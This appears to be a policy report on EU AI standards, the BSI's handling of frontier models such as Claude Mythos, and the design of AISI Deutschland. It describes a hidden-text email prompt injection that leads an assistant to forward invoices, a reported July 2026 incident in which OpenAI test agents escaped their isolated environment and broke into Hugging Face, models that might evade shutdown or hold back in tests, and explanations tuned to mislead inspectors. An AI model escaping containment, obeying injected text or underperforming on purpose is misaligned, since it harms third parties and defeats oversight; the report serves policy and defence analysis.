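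Trade unions and other critics thought the process was too closed even before that. In a presentation to standards officials, ETUC (2026) said that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. The national bodies hold the votes, and the unions don't have an expert in each of the 34 member countries. Unions have a formal right to give an opinion, which ETUC called "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". About 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, among them consumer, equality and children's rights groups, but attending a meeting takes far fewer staff than working through hundreds of comments on a draft.

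The other complaint is about transparency. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Another document from her office, apparently on the same case, records that the complainants had asked which transparency rules bind CEN and CENELEC and how diverse the experts in JTC 21 are. Her requests are not binding, but they matter because a harmonised standard has legal effects and the public often can't find out who wrote it or who they work for.

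How much this matters depends on what the standard covers. If it specifies a file format for logs, few people outside the industry need a say. But suppose the exam program is robust for 99 percent of pupils and much less robust for those who write German as a second language, because it handles their errors poorly. An average over all pupils would hide the problem. Whether a standard requires separate results for such groups, and how large a gap it allows, is a question of equal treatment, even if it appears in a table of test parameters.

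In *Democracy must set the standard*, Ståhl wants to separate technical questions from political ones. He is a senior official at the European Trade Union Confederation, which sponsored the article. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, similarly wants standards to remain technical tools that don't interfere with workers' rights, as it writes in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*. Technical and political questions are hard to separate in AI because the AI Act names fundamental rights among the things its high-risk rules protect, so any standard that defines when a system is good enough involves some decision about those rights. Legislators could set the most sensitive thresholds themselves, but they would need the same scarce experts to do it well.

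Widening access to the committee would slow it down, since every additional group brings more comments to resolve. But the complaints about speed and access also have a common cause. If too few people can write a robustness test, the committee is slow, and the companies and testing firms that employ those people have more influence over the result. Paying independent experts to take part would help with both problems. The Commission's October proposal would strengthen duties to involve small companies, civil society and academics. It would also clarify when the Commission can issue "common specifications" as a fallback if a standard isn't ready. Issuing them would put a public authority in charge of the text, but would not by itself supply the missing knowledge.

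## What does the cybersecurity agency BSI do about frontier models?

The BSI researches attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI, publishes guidance, and talks to the companies that build frontier models. By October 2026, half a year after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the BSI had not tested the model itself. That month its president, Claudia Plattner, called for binding rules on AI agents.

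### The BSI's AI work before 2026

The BSI set up a centre of excellence for AI in 2019 and has had a site on the Saarland University campus in Saarbrücken since 2021. About 30 people worked there in November 2025, according to BSI slides titled *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025). The staff work in two units, one for security in AI and one for assessment methods and consumer protection.

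Much of the BSI's early AI work concerned narrow systems. According to the agency's overview of that work, it studied whether traffic-sign recognition works in bad weather and on dirty signs, and published security criteria for AI cloud services. One of its teams also used AI to win an international cryptography challenge in 2020.

The BSI began publishing guidance on language models soon after ChatGPT appeared. Its *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* (2023) is for companies and authorities that are considering such models. The first edition is dated 3 May 2023, and later editions added image and video generators. A separate guide shows developers how attacks on AI work in practice.

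One such attack needs no hacking skills. Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can send replies. An attacker sends an email with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The assistant may follow this instruction because a language model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from text it is only supposed to read. The company can limit the damage by having a person approve every email to a new address.

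A joint publication listed by Kühn applies this caution to whole systems. Its six design principles follow the "zero trust" approach, in which no part of a system trusts another merely because both are on the same network. The publication warns against blindly trusting a model's output and advises against fully autonomous operation without human oversight.

The BSI also became sceptical of explainable AI, which the federal AI strategy had promoted in 2018. In a 2025 white paper, the agency questioned whether assessors can safely rely on explanations that a program calculates after the fact. For example, a developer who knows the inspector's method might tune a hiring model so that the explanation points to work experience while the model relies on age.

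Foreign agencies led several of the BSI's joint papers. Britain and the United States led one on developing secure AI systems (2023), Australia one on using them (2024) and France one on cyber risks in the AI supply chain (2025). The BSI also worked with its G7 partners on a "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of a system's components. If someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company with this list can check whether its chatbot uses that component. Only the developer of a closed frontier model can write a complete list for it.

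The BSI also attended an international meeting on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025. dpa-AFX notes that until AISI Deutschland existed, the BSI did some of the work that other countries give to such institutes. (It now contributes the security side of the new institute.)

Most of this guidance helps people build, use or protect AI. The BSI also examined how AI helps attackers, and found that language models lower the barriers to malicious activity and make attacks more efficient. That finding covers language models in general. Judging how dangerous a particular frontier model is requires more information about that model, and in April 2026 the BSI had very little.

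### Germany and Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every widely used operating system and browser. It gave selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Mythos so that they could fix their software, but did not release the model to the public. The British institute UK AISI tested Mythos and found it better than earlier models at simulated attacks on computer networks.

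The BSI was not able to test Mythos. dpa-AFX's *KI findet Schwachstellen* reported on 10 April that, according to Plattner, the agency had gained some insight into how Mythos worked by talking to its developers in person. She took Anthropic's claims very seriously and expected upheaval in how people deal with vulnerabilities. She said the development, taken to its logical conclusion, could mean that no unknown classic software vulnerabilities remain in the medium term. Attackers would then have to find other ways in, such as tricking employees into giving up their passwords.

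That would be good in the long run, but the transition is dangerous. When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it fixes. If a model can do this in an hour, attackers have nearly six weeks to exploit the flaw at a hospital that takes six weeks to install the patch.

The National Security Council, the government's highest security body, met in secret to discuss the model, according to osna.fm's *German Government Warns Over US AI "Mythos" Potential to Skyrocket Cyberattack Risks*, which cites Handelsblatt. The public debate was partly about banks, which are a worry because many run old software and rely on the same few service providers, so one vulnerability could affect several at once.

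Officials said little in public about their own systems. The finance ministry told the news agency dpa that the federal administration's IT service provider was analysing the situation, but it refused to give details because the subject was too sensitive.

German police and intelligence services use unknown vulnerabilities themselves, for instance to read terrorists' encrypted messages. dpa's *Claude Mythos* reported on 24 April that some German officials feared such access might in future be available only to selected US agencies.

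The BSI's job is to get security holes fixed, but it answers to the interior ministry, which is also responsible for agencies that benefit when some stay open. Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of parliament who helps oversee the intelligence services, praised Plattner's warnings but accused people in that ministry of fighting any regulation of how the state handles vulnerabilities. This could also affect the BSI's access, because a developer might hesitate to tell it about unfixed holes if the developer suspects that another agency under the same ministry would like to use them.

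The BSI had made no further progress by June, when Bitkom complained in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) that the government did not have a detailed enough picture of what frontier models can do. In October, the AfD submitted a Kleine Anfrage (a written parliamentary question that the government must answer) about Mythos, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026).

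The government gave its clearest account in late October. The BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not yet run its own tests, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, which summarises two answers to parliament. In April, Plattner had said that her agency had not been able to test the model, which suggests that the problem was access. The October statement leaves open whether Anthropic had refused, the BSI had stopped asking, or the agency lacked the staff and equipment.

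### What an agency can learn without testing a model

Talking to developers is useful because they know how they trained the model, what surprised them and which safeguards they added. They can also tell the BSI about vulnerabilities the model has found. If Anthropic reports one in software that German hospitals use, the BSI can help get it fixed without using Mythos itself.

The BSI can't easily check what developers tell it. A developer has reasons to make a model sound powerful to customers and safe to regulators, and it chooses which results to share. To use a figure like "thousands of vulnerabilities" in a risk assessment, the BSI would need to know how many false alarms there were, how much computing time each discovery took and how much human experts helped. It would also want to know whether anyone had tried the model on software that matters mainly in Germany.

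A foreign institute like UK AISI has less reason to present the model favourably, but its results can still be imprecise. Suppose an institute reports that a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Even at 7 percent, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). The BSI could therefore conclude from such a report that the danger is serious, even though it couldn't quantify it precisely.

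The BSI could not conclude much about a particular German waterworks. The simulated network may have had no one defending it or used different control software. The institute may also have tested an early version of the model, or one without the safeguards that customers get. The institute may keep the most useful details secret or share them only with close partners.

Testing the model itself would let the BSI choose the targets, repeat the attempts and check whether a safeguard works. Besides access to the model, the agency would need realistic copies of German systems, computing power and people who can get the best performance out of a model. The roughly 30 people in Saarbrücken already had plenty of other work.

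### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged this on 21 July. The German government called the attack a "paradigm shift", according to *OpenAI-KI außer Kontrolle* (Satter and Ersen, 2026). On 22 July, the government adopted a cybersecurity strategy for the federal administration, meant to clarify who is responsible for fending off attacks. The strategy came only a day after OpenAI's announcement, so it can hardly have been a response to it.

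In an interview with Reuters the next day, Plattner said the AI had taken its task too seriously and caused unintended collateral damage. On that account, a safety failure led to a security incident. Wacket (2026), in *BSI-Chefin warnt nach KI-Hackerangriff*, quotes her asking how to set limits that agents "cannot break out of". She also asked people to imagine an agent deciding that switching off a city's electricity would help its task.

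Her example of an AI that does great damage without malice or a human attacker comes close to the catastrophic risks in the international debate. But the damage she described was a power cut, which people can repair, and her practical advice was ordinary cybersecurity. She said companies should use AI to find their own vulnerabilities before attackers do, and then "patch, patch and patch".

This is sound advice, but some companies may find it hard to follow. Satter and Ersen report that Hugging Face analysed the attack with two Chinese models. Unlike many US models, these could also be used for cyber defence. Safeguards that stop criminals from asking a model about security holes can also stop defenders, and German companies have no say in what a US developer blocks.

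In August the BSI and the Verfassungsschutz, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, warned that attackers were increasingly using advanced models to automate their work. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *German Authorities Warn of Increased AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) connects the warning with recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the government's October answer, the BSI also examined the Hugging Face incident. Both companies are based in the United States, so the BSI probably depended on what they were willing to share.

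Deutscher Bundestag's *KI-Einsatz bei Cyberangriffen nur eingeschränkt nachweisbar* (2026) reports that by mid-November the government had not been able to prove the direct use of generative AI in any IT security incident at a federal body, though it assumed that attackers were already using AI to support their activities. Such use can go undetected because a well-written phishing email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The BSI's warnings therefore rested mostly on what models had done elsewhere and on what the agency expected them to do next.

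### Plattner's case for binding rules

Plattner went further in October 2026, telling the magazine Spiegel that the big AI providers in both the United States and China lacked the commitment and seriousness to prevent incidents with uncontrolled agents. OpenAI had promised to strengthen its safeguards after the July incident. Plattner wanted regulation that went beyond voluntary commitments and "the promise to be a little more careful in future", as dpa-AFX's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026) quotes her.

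She argues that the usual political instruments are not enough and that rules have to start with the technology. Anyone who encounters an agent should be able to find out what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do. An oversight body would have to check that providers follow the rules. Providers that fail to prevent uncontrolled attacks could face questions of liability, because "it is their product".

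She did not describe how this would work technically. *Gesetzliche Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI-Agenten*, by the anonymous blogger aimo_admin (2026), had sketched several methods a month earlier. An agent could state its name and operator with every request, much as a web browser does now. A digital signature traceable to a certified provider would be harder to fake, but it needs an organisation to issue and check certificates. A public register could assign each commercial agent a number.

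Suppose a company's travel agent program wants to book a hotel. The hotel's website checks the signature, sees which company sent the agent and reads that it may spend up to 500 euros. If the agent then tries to open the hotel's customer database, the website refuses and knows whom to call. It is harder to see what these rules would do about an agent that has escaped from a test:

| Plattner's question | A possible rule | What it would do about an escaped agent |
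| --- | --- | --- |
| What kind of AI is it? | Each request names the model and version | Little, if the agent can leave the information out |
| Who owns it? | A signature leads back to a registered company | Speeds up the search for the source, if the signature is still attached |
| Who gave it its task? | The operator keeps a record of each task | Helps investigators afterwards |
| What may it do? | Other systems check a list of permitted actions | Stops it where the check works, but not where it finds a security hole |

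Identifying the source of the attack would have had some value in July. Hugging Face suspected a leading AI developer because the attack code was so sophisticated, but OpenAI didn't admit responsibility until the week after Hugging Face published news of the attack. In a faster attack on a power grid, a delay like that would matter a great deal.

### Objections and the government's position

The blogger, who supports mandatory labels, concedes that criminals will not label their agents. Websites could turn away agents without a valid signature, but a criminal's agent can pose as a person using a browser. To catch it, websites would have to look for suspicious patterns or make visitors prove that they are human, which is a nuisance for everyone else. The rule would work better where access is already restricted, as in a bank's interface for business customers, than on the open web.

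A list of permissions has a similar weakness, because it helps only if something outside the agent enforces it. OpenAI's agents were already supposed to stay in an isolated environment, and they got out. Plattner's July question about limits that agents can't break out of is therefore more important, and it is largely an unsolved research problem.

A provider might also answer that the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, which the AI Office can now enforce for new models, already cover this, and it would be reasonable to try those first. But Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung* points out that the Act has no separate concept of an AI agent. A developer could also argue that the Act doesn't yet cover a model in an internal test, because its definition leaves out unreleased research models. Plattner has a good case that the rules need updating on these points.

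Plattner's point about liability also matters because, without a rule, providers can try to settle the question in their own favour. The same legal blog describes an agent from xAI that has been making phone calls for users in the United States since November 2026. It has to introduce itself as a virtual assistant, which is the kind of identification Plattner wants, but xAI's terms make the user solely responsible for the calls. That may be fair if the user told the agent to harass someone, but it is much less fair if the agent does something only its developer could have prevented.

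Liability is less useful for the worst cases. It gives a developer a reason to prevent damage it could afford to pay for, but no company could compensate a country for months without electricity. Once the damage exceeds what the developer can pay, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Checks before the damage matter more for such risks. The Greens want both liability and checks, and their November motion would make providers and their executives liable and enlarge the BSI, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026).

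Germany could do little of this alone, and Plattner had called for worldwide action in July. She made her demand in the same year that Merz campaigned for lighter AI rules.

In its answers to parliament in late October, the government was more cautious than Plattner. Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026) reports that the government saw a need for more research on the safety of powerful AI and supported common safety standards. According to mobiFlip, it wanted to expand AISI Deutschland, develop reliable tests and spend up to 250 million euros on a framework contract for secure AI platforms. None of these measures would oblige a provider to identify its agents. The government planned no separate report on the overall risks of generative AI, pointing instead to its continuous monitoring and existing European rules.

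## What is AISI Deutschland, and what can it do now?

AISI Deutschland is the federal government's institute for studying advanced AI models. In early December 2026 it was still a joint operation of two existing agencies, the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. It could examine models it had access to, advise ministries and work with institutes abroad, but it had no power over AI developers. The government had not published the institute's budget, its staff size or the name of a director.

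### From Seoul to Berlin

Britain opened the first government AI safety institute in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany, nine other countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. According to Pralle and colleagues, the signatories committed to supporting the development of AI safety institutes and fostering networks between them. A country can do this without founding an institute of its own.

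The international network of institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with nine countries and the EU as members. Germany and Italy were the only Seoul signatories missing. The AI Office took part for the EU, so Germany was represented only indirectly. Members have since tested models together, partly to learn whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. A country outside the network has little say in which languages the members test.

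On 8 June 2026, the National Security Council decided to found a German institute. The decision formally carries out the Seoul commitment, made a little over two years earlier, but its timing probably has more to do with Mythos, a model the government had not been able to test that spring. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger promised "top expertise from world-class experts" who would quickly test new models such as Mythos, according to dpa-AFX.

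The government was less specific about the organisation, telling the Bundestag in July that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure. On 28 August a Politico newsletter reported that the institute would be based in Berlin, according to *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026). On 31 August the two lead ministries announced that it had started work, and dpa-AFX noted that there was no ceremony or photo call. In early August a BMDS spokesperson had already described the institute's core as operational, so work probably began before the announcement.

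### Two agencies under two ministries

In the first phase, which the government calls "virtual", the institute uses the structures and expertise of the BSI for security and of the Bundesnetzagentur for safety. The BMDS and the BMI share the lead. A second phase is supposed to add subjects and capacity.

The official examples of safety work involve a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour on an X-ray. Both are errors in finished products, which the Bundesnetzagentur and other market surveillance authorities deal with anyway. Readers can learn little from these examples about what a safety team would do with a frontier model.

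invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), which draws on government information, gives a better idea. It describes the two agencies as looking closely at leading models, especially at cyber risks and "increasingly" at loss of control. In June the council's decision had seemed to be mainly about cybersecurity, so the subject apparently grew within three months. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests.

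Loss of control is hard to assign to either agency. A model that evades a shutdown without anyone misusing it is a safety problem, which belongs to the Bundesnetzagentur. But testing whether the model could escape a secured network requires people who know how to break into networks, and they are more likely to work at the BSI. A joint institute makes sense for such cases, provided the two teams work on the same tests.

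It is also unclear how much of the institute is in Berlin. Both agencies have their headquarters in Bonn, and the BSI's AI centre is in Saarbrücken. According to reports that Pralle and colleagues cite, the government chose Berlin for this phase to keep the institute close to the ministries it advises. That requires a few people in Berlin who can brief a minister at short notice, and the others could work elsewhere.

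Because AISI Deutschland is virtual, one of the agencies or ministries involved would presumably have to sign the agreement if a developer offered an early version of a model in return for confidentiality. That body would also have to decide which officials may see the test results, because their colleagues enforce laws against technology companies.

### What the institute has produced

The ministries' announcement and later government statements give the institute six tasks. The right-hand column shows what was publicly visible about three months after the announcement.

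| Task | Visible by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Assess the risks and opportunities of AI models for Germany | No published evaluation of a model |
| Strengthen Germany's resilience | Nothing under the institute's own name; the BSI continues its warnings and guidance |
| Advise the federal government | Hard to see from outside, since such advice can be confidential |
| Pass security findings to business and civil society | No published findings |
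| Cooperate with European and transatlantic partners | Talks with France, the UK and the AI Office; a joint public appearance |
| Work towards common standards | No published standard or test method |

The joint appearance was a panel in Berlin on 23 September. AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026) lists Daniela Brönstrup, vice-president of the Bundesnetzagentur; Luise Kranich, a department head at the BSI; and Konstantin Sietzy, a deputy director at UK AISI. Of the three, only Sietzy was listed with a post at an AI institute.

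Three months is a short time to judge AISI Deutschland by. UK AISI published its first test results in May 2024, about half a year after it opened, and it had grown out of an existing government taskforce. A German evaluation in the first half of 2027 would be about as fast. The lack of a published plan for an evaluation is a bigger concern, because outsiders have nothing to measure the institute against.

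The first task is broader than the work described in the Seoul statement, which covers institutes that do safety research, test AI systems or develop guidance. The German institute is also supposed to assess the opportunities AI offers. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt went further and said the institute provides the basis for Germany to catch up internationally in AI.

In cybersecurity, one test can serve both halves of this task. Testing how many security holes a model finds in German hospital software shows both what an attacker could do with the model and how much it could help the software's maker. The two halves overlap less for other dangers. A study of how much AI could raise productivity in mechanical engineering doesn't show whether a model resists being switched off, and the same few experts can't do both at once.

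### Staff and money

No official figure for the institute's staff is public. The BSI's AI centre has roughly 30 people, but some of them may not work for the institute, and the number of people the Bundesnetzagentur contributes is unknown. The Bundesnetzagentur took on most of its AI Act duties in the same summer, so it also needs its AI specialists for market surveillance and its advice service for companies.

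The government's most recent answer on the subject came in late October, in the parliamentary paper Drucksache 21/8727. According to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), the government had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, and wanted to expand it step by step. mobiFlip reported on the same day that the government intended to expand the institute so that it could evaluate powerful AI independently. The two statements are compatible, but neither gives a schedule or a funding amount.

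A step-by-step approach lets the ministries find out which tests the two agencies can manage by themselves before spending money on a new organisation. The drawback is that a specialist with an offer from an AI company is unlikely to wait for a job whose employer, salary and location are all undecided.

The 2027 budget doesn't clarify this. The BMDS expected to have 5.3 billion euros, most of it for broadband and the digitalisation of public administration. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, a netzpolitik.org article from November 2026, found that only three of the more than 80 titles in the ministry's section of the core budget mention AI in their descriptions. The ministry announced 80 million euros for AI applications in administration and business but did not answer the outlet's question about how its AI spending is divided.

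Money for the institute could be in one of the broader titles, or in the budgets of the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. A large sum for 2027 seems unlikely, because the government still had no financial plan for the institute during the budget talks. For comparison, Pralle and colleagues put UK AISI's funding at 66 million pounds a year, and most proposals in the German debate are for 60 to 75 million euros or more.

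### Computing power and access to models

The government has not announced any computing power for the institute. How much it needs depends on which models it wants to test.

A closed model runs on its developer's computers. Testers send it tasks over the internet and need little hardware of their own, apart from the simulated networks they let it attack. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, has to run on the tester's machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to load. A high-end AI chip has 141 gigabytes, so the institute would need at least eight chips for one copy. A server of that size costs a few hundred thousand euros, which a federal agency can afford, but running thousands of long attempts at a simulated attack would take many such servers.

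Access is the harder problem for closed models. The institute has no publicly known agreement with an AI developer, but it can test a lot without one. It can download open-weight models, including several leading Chinese ones, and remove their safeguards to see what a determined attacker could get out of them. It can also buy ordinary access to any closed model on the market, as long as the developer's terms allow the tests.

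The institute needs a developer's cooperation for the tests that matter most to a government:

- Testing a model before its release gives agencies time to warn hospitals or power companies.
- Testing a closed model with its safeguards switched off shows what it can do if someone gets around them. A test of the public version might find only that the model refuses.
- Detailed records of how a model worked through a task can help testers tell whether it failed because it couldn't do the task or because it held back.

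The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so a German institute that tested only models it could download would tend to learn about dangers late. It would still learn how to run such tests, and a developer has more reason to share a new model with testers who have already shown they can produce useful results.

### No power to give orders

AISI Deutschland has no regulatory mandate. The BSI says it is designed not to regulate or carry out market surveillance. The institute can't demand documents, enter a company's premises, delay a model's release or impose a fine.

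Suppose its testers find that a new US model can write code that switches off a common type of control unit in home solar systems. If an attacker did this to hundreds of thousands of roofs at once, the power grid could become unstable. The institute could inform the ministries and ask the developer to add a safeguard, and the developer could decline. Anything beyond that would be up to other bodies:

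1. The BSI could warn the public and the manufacturer of the control units under its own powers.
2. The Bundesnetzagentur could ask the European Commission to act against the model's developer.
3. The AI Office could examine the model and, if necessary, have the Commission restrict it or order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market.

The staff who made the discovery may work for one of the first two bodies, so the warning might reach the right people quickly. For the same reason, a developer may hesitate to show the institute anything in confidence. The government has published no procedure for such a case. According to Wählisch, what happens when researchers uncover a serious risk matters far more than the choice of city, which took up much of the public debate.

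### London, Paris and Brussels

German ministers named UK AISI as their model, but in its first phase AISI Deutschland looks more like its French counterpart, INESIA, founded in early 2025. As Wählisch notes, INESIA is not a separate legal entity either. It brings together four existing public bodies.

| | AISI Deutschland | UK AISI | INESIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Virtual institution of two agencies; permanent form undecided | Part of the British science and technology ministry | No legal entity of its own; four existing bodies |
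| Staff | Not published | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Drawn from the four bodies |
| Annual budget | Not published | 66 million pounds | No separate figure known |
| Powers over developers | None | None; works through voluntary agreements | None of its own |

The four French bodies include a computer science research institute (Inria), a national testing laboratory (LNE) and the cybersecurity agency. Germany has comparable organisations, such as the DFKI, but built the core of its institute from two authorities that also enforce laws. Pralle and colleagues attribute UK AISI's success to higher pay than in the rest of the civil service, priority access to computing power and a clear separation between its scientific work and regulation. So far, the German institute shares only this separation, and only formally, because regulators make up its core.

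Germany has issued joint statements with the UK and France, which indicate that AISI Deutschland is meant to join the international network. By August it was also exchanging information with the AI Office. These contacts matter because Germany lacks UK AISI's experience of testing models before release and the AI Office's legal powers over developers, which the UK also lacks. The models UK AISI has tested before release include Anthropic's Mythos series and GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

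Those powers could help Germany indirectly. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a GPAI model to investigate systemic risks, demand access to it and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These experts might include German specialists, although nobody has established whether staff of a national institute would count as independent. They would also have to follow the Act's confidentiality rules, so they might learn things they could not freely report to the German government.

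Legal powers don't guarantee quick access. In June, The Decoder found no official statement that the EU had successfully worked with Anthropic or OpenAI on cybersecurity tests. Bloomberg had reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get access to Mythos, but ENISA could not comment on the report even after several days of requests.

Voluntary access has limits too. Pralle and colleagues cite recent reports that even UK AISI may struggle to get access to models before their release. When it does, it may have to withhold the most useful details from Germany to protect the developer's secrets.

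## What should AISI Deutschland cover, and how independent should it be?

Most groups that have published plans for AISI Deutschland want a scientific institute that studies the gravest dangers of frontier models and has no power over the companies that build them. The main exception is a group of researchers who want it to also study everyday uses of AI. One difficulty with the majority's plan is that developers may share more with an institute that is independent of regulators, but regulators are the ones who can act on what it finds. The institute's permanent design was still undecided in early December 2026.

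### Four dangers or a much longer list

KIRA, a think tank on the risks and effects of AI, proposed a German institute almost 15 months before the National Security Council decided to found one. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, gave it at most three jobs: spotting new trends in AI early, advising the government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on AI-enabled threats to national security. They did not want it to study the social effects of AI in general. They worried mainly about depending on allies. An American or British institute might not pass on a warning in time, especially if the warning touched its own country's interests, and the institute would need someone in the German government who could understand the details.

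Bitkom proposed something similar in June 2026. Its institute would study four dangers: cyberattack capabilities, misuse of models to develop weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and mass manipulation. The institute would test current and upcoming models, research safeguards and write regular reports for the Chancellery, the National Security Council and several ministries. Bitkom wants to leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already handle them. It also wants to keep the institute out of work on AI competitiveness and data centres, so that politicians can't use the institute for other purposes.

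Researchers at the DFKI want a much wider remit. According to Wählisch, they would also have the institute look at ethics, privacy and human oversight, and at how employers, hospitals, police forces and public offices use AI. *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, a page by CERTAIN, a research initiative on trustworthy AI, describes a detailed concept by Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of the DFKI, with four colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and CISPA, a cybersecurity research centre in Saarbrücken. Baum calls the proposed institute "a roof with interfaces". It would connect the authorities with standards bodies, frontier AI companies, German industry and science. He wants to avoid simply adding another centre to a fragmented field.

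Pralle and colleagues mention a broader design that a group of researchers proposed in October 2025, before Mythos revived the question in 2026. It is probably the same concept that CERTAIN describes, but CERTAIN gives no date, so the match is unconfirmed.

The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) has a narrower interest than any of them. In its lobbying register entry, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), it says it wants an institute to prepare Germany for AI-supported cyberattacks.

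| Who | What the institute should study | Main aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KIRA | AI trends and AI-enabled threats to national security | Less reliance on warnings from allies |
| Bitkom | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, mass manipulation | A clear picture of frontier models for the government |
| German AI Association | AI-supported cyberattacks | Less dependence on foreign models for security |
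| DFKI researchers | Frontier models, and also privacy, ethics, human oversight and AI in work, health, public services and policing | Enabling the use of AI, without fragmenting the field |
| Federal government | Risks and opportunities of AI models for Germany | Resilience and better advice to ministers |

The best argument for a short list is that the institute will be small. If it has 40 testers, ten can work on each of Bitkom's four dangers. Adding the seven subjects that Wählisch attributes to the DFKI researchers would leave fewer than four testers per subject, too few to do much about, say, AI in healthcare.

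A narrow institute would also do work that is no other German body's main job. German authorities will be able to order changes to a discriminatory hiring tool but not to a model that helps people make pathogens, so the government can hope for little more than early warning about such a model. An institute that spent half its time on hiring tools would be adding advice in a field that already has regulators.

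But those regulators often lack people who understand language models, which is the strongest argument for a wider remit. It would be wasteful to bar the government's best testers from helping the regulators.

Some subjects also fall on both sides of Bitkom's line. Much the same experiment would show how persuasive a chatbot is, whether the concern is consumer protection, as when it talks a pensioner out of her savings, or mass manipulation, as when it changes the minds of a million voters. Human oversight is an even clearer example. A researcher could give caseworkers a model's recommendations, some of them wrong, and measure how often they notice the errors. The result would matter for welfare claimants now. It would also give some indication of whether an administrator would notice an AI agent that had begun to work against its instructions, which is a loss-of-control question.

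Separating models from their uses would probably work better. The institute would study what a frontier model can do and how well people can supervise it, including where the results bear on present harms. The market surveillance authorities would study what a particular hospital or employer does with the model. This would leave most of the DFKI researchers' list outside the institute's scope but keep human oversight within it.

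Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Bitkom says its members include nearly all the global players in the digital economy, and many members would rather not have another public body examining their products. The DFKI and CISPA could expect a share of the work from an institute with "interfaces" to science. Bitkom, by contrast, wants the institute's research mandate to be clearly separate from those of existing research institutions.

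The government has so far gone beyond Bitkom's list on economic matters, but not on ethics or labour. The institute is also meant to advise the government on the economic potential of AI, according to *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an*. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reports that the official description includes innovation alongside security and strategic advice, although the digital ministry also cited the growing risk of loss of control as a reason for the institute.

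### Would a developer show its secrets to a regulator?

An American developer might well refuse to let AISI Deutschland test a model two months before its release. The test would produce a record of what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, and one of the institute's two agencies, the Bundesnetzagentur, can ask the European Commission to use its powers against a model's provider. The developer's lawyers would point out that a voluntary test could lead to an investigation, and that the developer could refuse without penalty.

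Pralle and colleagues make this argument against the institute's present structure, and they extend it to the BSI, which has its own enforcement powers. They add that a vague mandate makes the problem worse, because a company that shares confidential material needs to know whether it is dealing with a scientific partner or a body that may become a regulator in two years. They suggest that the institute give the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur only general findings about the risks of frontier AI, and nothing about a particular developer that either agency could use as evidence.

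Fox and Leicht argued in 2025 that an institute without regulatory tasks would find it easier to win the companies' trust. They also thought that the AI Office couldn't take the place of such an institute, because it is a regulator and has no mandate for national security.

The argument for separating the institute from regulators is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The BSI's failure to test Mythos in spring 2026 doesn't prove it, since the reason isn't publicly known. UK AISI has no regulatory powers and has tested several models before release, which supports Pralle and colleagues. But they also note that even UK AISI may struggle to get early access to models, so separation from regulators may help without being enough.

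Bitkom has a different explanation for the British success. It thinks developers give UK AISI access to unreleased models because they benefit from its expertise, which the institute has shown at leading AI conferences and in a study in *Science*. If Bitkom is right, an excellent team inside a regulator might get more access than a mediocre one with full legal separation. A decree or statute can change AISI Deutschland's legal position, but building a reputation takes years, so it makes sense to start now.

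### What happens to a dangerous finding

Wählisch focuses on what should happen after the institute's researchers find something serious. He warns that technically impressive work could change nothing without a formal process for acting on test results. He wants the government to settle in advance which authority can demand corrections, when the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the AI Office must be involved, and when to inform the public.

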